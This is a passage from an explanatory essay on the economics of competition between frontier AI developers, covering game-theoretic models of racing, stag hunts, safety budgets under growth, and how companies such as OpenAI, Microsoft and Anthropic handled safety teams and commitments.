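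The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, because the danger outweighs the prize. The firms continue to race even then. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and "hope to be the one that wins".

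In the two-firm example, let 0 now stand for a world in which nobody builds the system, and suppose that both firms value a disaster at −400. Winning hastily is then worth −25 on average (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400), which is worse than if nobody built the system. But if its rival is hasty, a firm can expect −55 by hurrying, −69 by being careful and −85 by dropping out, which would guarantee its rival's win. The firm therefore does best by hurrying, even though it would rather nobody built the system.

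Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Under this explanation, an executive can do both without being hypocritical or confused. But it may not be what motivates any particular executive, who may also believe that his own company would be a safer winner than its rivals, or that warnings attract investors.

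In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. More money makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number and safer when it is below, because a firm that then expects to gain from winning spends some of the money on safety so that it survives to benefit.

Economic models differ on whether a high enough risk of catastrophe would make firms stop or slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a greater danger widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy a system at an expected loss. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slower pace is the only outcome firms can settle on when the risk is high enough. The first paper assumes that only the winner earns anything, which gives a firm much less reason to stop than if it could keep earning from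 the technology it already has.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

A race can be too fast because each developer wants to take the prize from the others, and because part of the danger falls on others. This externality would remain even if being first brought no prize. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

His model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level with a system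 that might cause a catastrophe. Delay reduces the overall risk only if safety researchers learn fast enough to make up for the longer exposure.

When the three developers race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a limit that binds all three, the share that maximises their joint profits is 0.06%. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. If the limit could delay them by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

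Developers would still need a limit even if they spent more on safety. If every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing developers would lose part of the benefit by going faster, raising the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%.

The race is so much faster because each developer needs a much larger reduction in danger before it will accept another month of delay. Arriving a month later costs a developer 0.25% of the value of its stake because it waits longer for its money, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. A catastrophe would destroy all three developers' stakes, but each developer counts only its own third. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the danger by three times the combined 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month. (Gan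 measures danger by adding up the monthly risks.) Under a common rule, everyone arrives together, so delay doesn't reduce anyone's chance of winning, and the developers count the danger to all three stakes. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by only 0.25%.

| What drives the developers | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
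|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under a common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest next cuts it to 6%. That second step accounts for 39% of the total reduction. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the reduction to removing the contest.

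The two causes multiply each other, so neither order is the correct one. The contest adds 2.5% to what a month is worth to a developer, and the externality triples that to 7.5%. The extra 5% comes from both causes together and can't be divided between them. In this model, either remedy would do a lot of good on its own, and applying one would reduce the benefit of adding the other.

One developer acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this fall is about 27% of what a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down in response. Gan found that this depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals respond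 to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of each developer's stake, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Any part of that share not explained by the losses from waiting or the externality is therefore attributed to the contest. If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take about 29 months and carry a 49% risk.

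The starting risk matters even more. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65% to 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 11.8%, waiting costs and the externality are enough to push developers past 50% even without a contest. Gan notes that surveyed AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, which are below that level, but argues that a full-speed race should be riskier than these general estimates.

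Adding developers raises the risk in Gan's model too, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. That agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and mostly with Armstrong and colleagues. All three models start from similar assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Does safety cost speed, and who suffers in a disaster?

All three models assume that a developer must give up some speed to be safer. This is at least partly true, because a chip running safety tests cannot train a new model at the same time. But it is not true of safety work that also helps sell the product.

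The models also treat the trade-off differently. In Gan's model, computing power used for customers earns nothing, so developers free to choose would move it all into safety research. Gan prevents this by fixing the share that goes to safety. His model can therefore explain why developers leave too little time for safety research, but not why they give it a small budget.

The assumption that winning is worth much more than losing has a bigger effect. If losing were worth 60 in the two-firm example instead of 20, two careful firms could expect 76 each, while a firm that hurried alone could expect only 73.2. A firm would then have no reason to hurry if its rival was careful, though it would still hurry if its rival did. Losing is worth more when customers can easily switch to a later model.

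Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, partly on the grounds that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. If developers do overestimate it, correcting that belief would help, but while they hold it they will hurry as much as if it were true.

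Finally, the models assume that a disaster hits every competitor. Bova and colleagues point out that a disaster well short of extinction could do this, for example by leading governments to ban the technology completely. But many accidents would mainly hurt the company responsible and help its rivals. Suppose a disaster in the two-firm example ruins only the winner, and the other firm then takes the whole prize of 100. Each firm still does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. But two hasty firms can now expect 57.5 each, almost as much as the 59.5 they could expect if both were careful, so they have little to gain from ending the race even though it remains dangerous.

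Competing firms gain nothing from a common limit on haste if the harm falls entirely on outsiders. A firm that hurries alone can then expect 92, compared with 60 if both firms are careful, so the temptation to hurry is much stronger. If both hurry, each can still expect 60, because neither bears the harm from the extra accidents. Many of the harms that concern AI ethics, such as a biased loan decision, are closer to this case than to a catastrophe that destroys the developer. Firms that would welcome a common limit to prevent a catastrophe may have no such reason to want one against bias.

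## When does competition leave safety intact?

In the two-firm example, a firm had no reason to hurry against a careful rival once losing was worth 60 instead of 20. Suppose losing is worth 70, winning is still worth 100, and everything else stays the same.

| What the firm can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 80.75 | 56.75 |
| Firm is hasty | 74.15 | 63.75 |

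A firm now loses 6.6 by hurrying if its rival is careful, so two careful firms have no reason to change. But a firm still gains 7 by hurrying if its rival is hasty, so neither of two hasty firms has a reason to change alone, even though each would gain 17 if both became careful.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his companion chases a hare catches nothing.

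In a prisoner's dilemma, a careful firm makes a sacrifice even when its rival is careful, so being sure of the rival doesn't help. In a stag hunt, a firm gives up nothing by being careful if its rival is careful too, so the danger is misjudging the rival. In this example, a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 51% likely to be careful (7 ÷ 13.6). It would need to be 78% sure if losing were worth 60, but only 28% sure if losing were worth 80. If losing were worth less than about 53, no amount of confidence would be enough, and if it were worth more than about 93, the firm would do best by being careful whatever its rival did.

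Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to work out when AI developers would cooperate on safety. A firm has more reason to cooperate if it is confident that its rival will too, if the outcome when both are careful is worth more to it, if the outcome when both rush is worth less, if it loses less by being the only careful one, and if it gains less by exploiting a careful rival. Changing the payoffs in these ways also builds trust, because a firm can more easily believe a promise that its rival has little reason to break. A company that visibly trusts its rival also gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads in the same way.

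Repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, because a company that exploits its rival may lose the rival's cooperation later. This works less well if one breakthrough could put a company years ahead, since its rival may have no later chance to punish it.

### How dangerous must racing be before firms slow down?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster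 might strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that start level with the threshold can avoid the hazard by pacing, or advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. Let this growth advantage be 0.10 a year and the safety speed be 0.6. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 6% if both pace. Pacing together costs them

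(1 − 0.6) × 0.10 = 0.04,

or four percentage points of growth a year, and it removes the hazard. Both firms therefore gain from pacing once the hazard of racing exceeds 4% a year. If the hazard is 6% and firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 11.1 times a firm's current annual profit and racing is worth 9.1 times.

Despite that joint gain, pacing is not the only stable outcome. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, a leader that slows down alone gives up growth at its own, higher rate, so it loses 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or ten percentage points a year. Against a rival that always races, the leader therefore benefits from slowing down only if the hazard is above 10%.

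| Hazard of racing | What two level firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 4% a year | Racing |
| 4% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing |

When the hazard is between 4% and 10%, the firms are in a stag hunt that continues over time. Neither firm stops pacing if it expects the other to respond by racing, because a race is worth less to both than pacing. The threat is believable because, at these hazards, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Pacing must also be worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every stage, so one firm with much more to gain from a race can prevent pacing.

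If capabilities are already above the safety threshold, the firms have to pause until safety catches up. Meanwhile, their profits stop growing and the systems already in use remain dangerous. With a 6% hazard and a 15% discount rate, a pause is worthwhile for two evenly matched firms only if safety can catch up within about 1.8 years. If one firm is ahead, it must also let the other catch up.

Hidden capabilities weaken restraint because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and releasing it, when the firm's rival can't see the model. At a safety speed of 0.6, each year of undetected racing gives a firm a lead equal to 0.4 years of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead after its rival starts racing. With the figures above, pacing can survive a delay of about four years if the hazard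 is 6%, but only about eleven months if it is 4.5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing progress earlier.

Even if these conditions hold, the firms tolerate a lot of danger before they slow down. They would still race at a hazard just under 4% a year, which is roughly a one in three chance of disaster over ten years. They count only their own lost profits, and would slow down sooner if they also counted harm to other people. Faster safety research would also make them slow down sooner. At a safety speed of 0.8, pacing would be more profitable than racing once the hazard exceeded 2% a year. But safety advances by itself in this model, so the model cannot show whether competing firms would fund the research.

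### Do players hold back in experiments?

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han roughly tests whether two players restrain themselves when both would benefit. In each round, a safe choice earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. The player who advanced furthest won 100 points, which tied players shared. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

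Two players who always chose safely could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafely could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Compared with always choosing safely, two players who always chose unsafely could therefore expect to lose nothing in the 10% group but most of their points in the 90% group. Yet the 60% and 90% groups behaved much alike, so a large shared interest in caution was not enough to make players cautious.

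Their opponents' behaviour seemed to matter more. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. This fits a stag hunt, in which people are careful as long as others are, and shows how one reckless move could spread. But the researchers had not set out to test this, and earlier moves by both players could have influenced later ones, so the figure does not establish that opponents' unsafe choices caused the difference.

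In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. People had chosen unsafely 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Claude Opus 5 took the risk almost every time when the maximum was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to the strategy that maximizes expected points.

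The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. One might expect a steady rise from models such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more competitors lead to more haste. But the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence against those models.

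The wording of the instructions had much larger effects. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers tested this thoroughly only on a different, smaller model. That model recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These results are better evidence of how language models respond to instructions than of how competition affects safety.

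### Waiting for a rival to make the mistake

Competition can also slow firms down if they can learn from one another's failures. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Once a system is released, everyone learns whether it is safe. Because developers build their systems in similar ways, each firm also learns something about its own system from the other's experience.

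Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is unsafe, and its private tests catch half of all unsafe systems. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 11%. If a rival has also released its own system, and the correlation between the two firms' risks is 0.5, the chance falls to 5% if the rival's system proved safe and rises to 43% if it proved unsafe. Suppose a disaster would cost the firm five times what a safe release earns. A release then makes money on average only if the chance of being unsafe is below about 17%, so an immediate release loses money on average in the first period. By waiting, the firm can release its system if the rival's succeeds and abandon it if the rival's fails.

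Choi and colleagues found that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms release a technology too early when its risk is fairly low. At higher risks, they hold back more than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes the other will go first. At still higher risks, neither releases in the first period, and they would make the same choice if they cooperated.

When firms' systems are similar, a firm learns more about its own system's safety from a rival's release, but it also loses more by waiting. If its own system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so by the time the firm enters the market it will probably face an established competitor. Choi and colleagues found that, overall, greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. In some cases, firms release too early only because each expects the other to, and they could equally well both wait.

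This kind of caution protects the firm that waits, while the first firm's customers and the public bear the risk of the experiment. It also depends on an assumption by Choi and colleagues that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That may be reasonable for a faulty medical tool, but not for a system its developers could no longer control.

### Is there a race to the top?

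Some people think competition makes AI safer. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. On this view, alignment is part of what customers are buying.

In 2022, OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions using human feedback, a method that grew partly out of safety research. Its raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The raters were not paying customers, but the result was early evidence that a company could make its product more attractive by making it do what people asked.

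In the original two-firm example, where losing is worth 20, customers could discourage haste by paying less for a system developed that way. If they paid at least 19% less, a firm would no longer gain by hurrying when its rival is careful. They would have to pay about 59% less for care to be the better choice even against a hasty rival. A moderate preference for reliability could therefore keep two careful firms careful, but it would take a very strong one to make them careful again once both were hurrying.

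Customers can reward care only if they can recognise it. A business that uses an AI model every day will notice invented facts and broken code, and it can switch to a more reliable supplier. It is much less likely to find out whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues compare this problem to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. They also point out that developers may misjudge the safety of their own systems, and then even a company that wants to satisfy careful customers will invest too little in safety.

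Liability can make up for some of what customers miss by making a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Askell and colleagues think drug companies most plausibly avoid a race to the bottom on safety because the law and the market make them bear more of the cost of their failures. But the threat of a lawsuit is weak if the harm is spread across society or is larger than the company and its insurers could pay. Choi and colleagues also found that even if liability is set so that two firms acting together would release their systems at the right time, competition between them can still lead them to release too early.

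Companies can also copy one another's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied developing more capable models to safety tests and stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This looks like a race to the top, since each company may have wanted to avoid seeming less responsible than the others. However, the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in autumn 2023, so competition may not be the only cause. Publishing a policy is also much cheaper than delaying a product to comply with it.

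Evidence from older industries suggests that shared practices last longer when someone can enforce them. Askell and colleagues describe two attempts by American companies to regulate themselves. Chemical companies set up Responsible Care, and nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects power plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

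## Why do safety budgets stay short in a rich industry?

A company with more money can pay for more safety work, so one might expect the shortage to ease as AI companies get richer. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Yet when it filed to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. (Compute means computing power.)

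Part of that shortage is ordinary, because data centres take years to build. Another part is positional and persists because each company needs more than its rivals have. The economist Fred Hirsch, who popularised the idea of positional goods in the 1970s, argued that growth cannot relieve this kind of scarcity, because people spend their higher incomes bidding against one another.

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of compute and use 90 to compete and 10 for safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total compute used to compete, so each has a 50% chance. If both labs' compute doubles, how they use the extra depends on whether the prize has grown too.

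Let V be the value of the prize, x the compute each lab uses to compete and s the compute it uses for safety. When the labs are level, one more unit spent competing is worth V/(4x) to a lab. Let one more unit of safety work be worth a/s, where a is larger the more the lab cares about safety. The lab has no reason to move compute either way when the two are equal, which means that

s/x = 4a/V.

If V stays the same, so does the ratio, and safety work doubles. If V also doubles, the ratio halves, and nearly all the extra compute goes into the contest.

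| Case | Compute per lab | Used to compete | Used for safety | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Compute doubles, prize does not | 200 | 180 | 20 | 50% |
| Compute and prize both double | 200 | 189.5 | 10.5 | 50% |

In the last case, each lab is twice as rich and cares as much as before, but it does only 5% more safety work. In practice, the prize probably has grown. Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its previous funding round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But a valuation is only a rough guide to what winning is worth.

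### Compute, people, attention and time

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but companies still compare their supplies anxiously. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, triple the previous year's amount. It put Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts and called its own growth "materially ahead and widening", according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. OpenAI wanted to impress investors, so its estimate of Anthropic's capacity may be unreliable. But the comparison shows that OpenAI's growth mattered partly because Anthropic had less capacity.

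Safety work uses the same chips as other AI work. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If every job needs 20% more compute, a fixed stock of chips can run about 17% fewer jobs.

Growth can also increase the sales a company loses by doing safety work. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic earned about $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 a year later. These are averages, not the revenue from one additional chip, but customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so reserving a chip for safety tests probably cost it much more revenue in 2026 than in 2025. Similarly, a worker who gets a pay rise can afford more days off but loses more pay for each one.

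The evidence for a shortage of skilled people is weaker. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure covers the whole field, so we may learn little from it about safety researchers. Coefficient made part of its grant to Resolution depend on successful hiring, which suggests that Coefficient did not expect money alone to fill the posts. Companies can raise pay, but if they all do, they will pay more for the same experienced people until somebody trains new ones.

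Safety also competes with other work for a company's existing staff. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and over $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the preceding year. The "well over 100" people it moved to security and alignment were therefore at least 2% of its staff.

Rapid growth can strain executives' attention, though nobody publishes figures on how they divide it. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic can hire more salespeople to look after them, but it still has one chief executive and one board. During OpenAI's code red, leaders similarly dropped other projects to respond to a rival.

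The 93 pages on risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are poor evidence of its leaders' priorities. Companies selling shares commonly list a great many risks, according to finance professor Jay Ritter in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic warned investors that using AI in its own research might make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety measures.

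More compute may be a poor substitute for time. Gan assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, and that the other half rises with the square root of the compute used. Quadrupling safety compute would then make learning only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take nine times as much, raising safety's share of the developer's total compute from 5% to 45%. Nobody has measured these returns, but if they are close to what Gan assumes, a rich company in a hurry could still learn too little about safety.

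### Is safety a luxury good?

Economists call something a luxury good if its income elasticity, the percentage change in spending on it divided by the percentage change in income, is above 1. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion while its safety spending rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Revenue has risen by 100% and safety spending by 50%, so the elasticity is 0.5 and safety is not a luxury good for this company. The company could truthfully announce a record safety budget even though safety's share of revenue had fallen from 10% to 7.5%.

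The nearest one can get to a real test is with Anthropic's research and development, which includes much more than safety. Tom's Hardware reports that this spending rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose 14-fold. The increases are 400% and 1,300%, so the elasticity is about 0.3. (Economists often use logarithms for changes this large, which would give about 0.6.)

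But revenue is a poor measure of income for a company that was funded largely by investors. Anthropic's operating loss fell from $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million a year later, The Indian Express reported. Adding each loss to revenue for the same period shows that total operating costs rose from about $3.3 billion to $17 billion, also roughly fivefold. The elasticity of research with respect to total spending is therefore about 1, and research's share of spending barely changed.

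A proper test would need several years of consistently defined data on each developer's spending on safety staff and safety compute, along with its total research spending, operating costs and revenue. It would also need data on how close rivals were, because revenue and competition can rise together. Otherwise, a falling share for safety could mean that the company cared less about safety as it grew, that safety work was costing it more sales, or that a rival had caught up.

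No frontier developer publishes such a series. Anthropic's main cost categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate category for safety. It also treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

### Do people care more about others as they get richer?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known argument that prosperity broadens people's concerns. In surveys from the early 1970s, he asked Western Europeans to choose the two most important of four national goals. He called people materialists if they chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and postmaterialists if they chose free speech and giving people more say in government. Younger people were more likely to be postmaterialists.

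Inglehart argued that people value most what is scarce, and that the conditions they grow up in shape their values for life. People who grew up after the Second World War were more likely to take food and safety for granted, so they gave more weight to other things. Later surveys partly supported him, because differences between generations persisted as people aged.

Critics argued that Inglehart's questions partly measured the state of the economy. When inflation was low, fewer people chose fighting rising prices as a priority, which could make them look more postmaterialist even if they were worried about losing their jobs. A 1992 Gallup survey of 24 countries also found that people in poorer countries were often as concerned about the environment as people in richer ones. Inglehart replied that people in poor countries might be concerned because their own air and water were dirty, while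 people in rich countries were concerned because their values had changed.

In the 1990s, Bengt Kriström and Pere Riera examined European surveys of what people would pay for a cleaner environment and found that richer people usually offered more money but a smaller share of their income. This suggests, but does not prove, that environmental protection is not a luxury good. The surveys measured what people would pay for a fixed improvement, whereas the usual test for a luxury good measures how the amount people buy at a given price changes with income, and the two income elasticities can differ.

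According to the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises with national income in poor countries and falls with it in richer ones. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found this pattern for some kinds of pollution in the early 1990s, though later researchers, notably David Stern, questioned the statistics. The pattern fits local pollutants such as sulphur dioxide better than carbon dioxide, whose harm falls mostly on people elsewhere. Rich countries can also look cleaner partly because they import goods from places with dirtier factories.

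Even where the curve holds, it does not show that wealth alone cleans the air. Grossman and Krueger thought the strongest link was through policy, because richer citizens demanded stricter rules and governments imposed them. If they were right, growth would have much less effect where a government refused to act.

Some evidence suggests that economic insecurity reduces concern. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched less for information about global warming. Because they compared changes within states over time, their study is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of rich and poor countries, though web searches are a crude measure of concern.

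All this research is about people and countries, so it is a weak guide to companies. If security is what matters, revenue may be the wrong measure. A developer can have billions in the bank and still fear losing its place to a rival within months. On Inglehart's account, a comfortable lead might do more to make it prioritize safety than another year of revenue growth.

### Does growth pay for care?

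Some people think growth is the best way to fund safety work, and that slowing the industry would shrink the budget. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while demand for Claude was soaring, and a poorer company might not have been able to afford the delay. Some employees of AI companies will also give part of their wealth to safety nonprofits.

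More capable AI might also make safety research cheaper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI systems. If so, slowing the development of such a researcher would delay that help. OpenAI adds that this does not make rapid self-improvement by AI systems desirable in itself.

A developer can slow its work on capabilities without shrinking the business that funds its safety research. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses capability research continues to acquire chips and study safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its existing models to customers. That income could support safety work during a pause, as long as rivals did not release something better in the meantime and take the customers.

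Whether extra money makes the industry safer depends partly on how many companies are competing to achieve AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe in a concentrated market, where a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but raises the risk in a crowded one. The argument that growth pays for care could therefore hold for an industry with two developers but not for one with ten.

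This also means taking resources away from developers can backfire. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capability.

Nobody knows which side of the dividing line the real industry is on. Anthropic's valuation suggests that investors expect to gain from its success, but it is little evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. So would every other investment, which gives investors little reason to demand a discount for that risk.

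In this model, firms in a concentrated market take extra care because they want to survive, so even there the extra care would not extend to AI ethics or AI welfare.

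## What have AI companies done with their safety commitments under pressure?

If competition forces companies to cut whatever doesn't help them win or survive, AI ethics should be among the first things they cut. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft each closed a team that studied the harm their products might do. Meta's team had about two dozen people, and the company said its product teams would take over the work. Twitter's team looked for bias in the site's algorithms. Elon Musk closed it within days of taking over the company, when he laid off about half the staff and said Twitter was losing over $4 million a day.

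Microsoft published a standard for responsible AI in June 2022, and its ethics and society team helped designers put such principles into practice. The team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft dismissed the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. The company still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

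Competition between AI developers can't explain all three closures. Meta and Twitter closed their teams before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, while technology companies were cutting jobs of every kind. The evidence that competition mattered is stronger at Microsoft. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive told the team in October 2022 that the company's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He was explaining an unwelcome decision to colleagues in private, so his account is better evidence than a press statement. The general layoffs don't explain the closure very well, because Microsoft cut less than 5% of its workforce but all of this team. None of the three companies had promised to employ a particular number of people on ethics, so none clearly broke a commitment.

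### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort, to be used over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to help the company meet its safety goals. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers may have more influence on a model than one in a separate department.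 But when safety researchers are scattered through a company, there is no team budget for outsiders to ask about.

Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days. Because of that conflict, the team might have lost its resources even if the company had faced no competition. However, Leike complained that products were taking priority, which points towards commercial pressure, and Fortune's sources described refusals over a longer period than the conflict.

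The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and its supply tripled every year, the promised 20 units would be 6.7% of its compute after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI also had not said how much the team would get in any given year, so it could have provided very little by May 2024 and still claimed, until it closed the team, that it would keep its promise.

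### Clauses about rivals, and shorter tests

Some companies wrote their commitments so that they could later weaken them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones.

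There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. In the two-firm example, a firm's caution did little to prevent a disaster if its rival was hasty, so a firm that gives up caution after its rival has done so adds only slightly to the danger. But the clauses also let the least careful company with a capable model release all the others from their promises.

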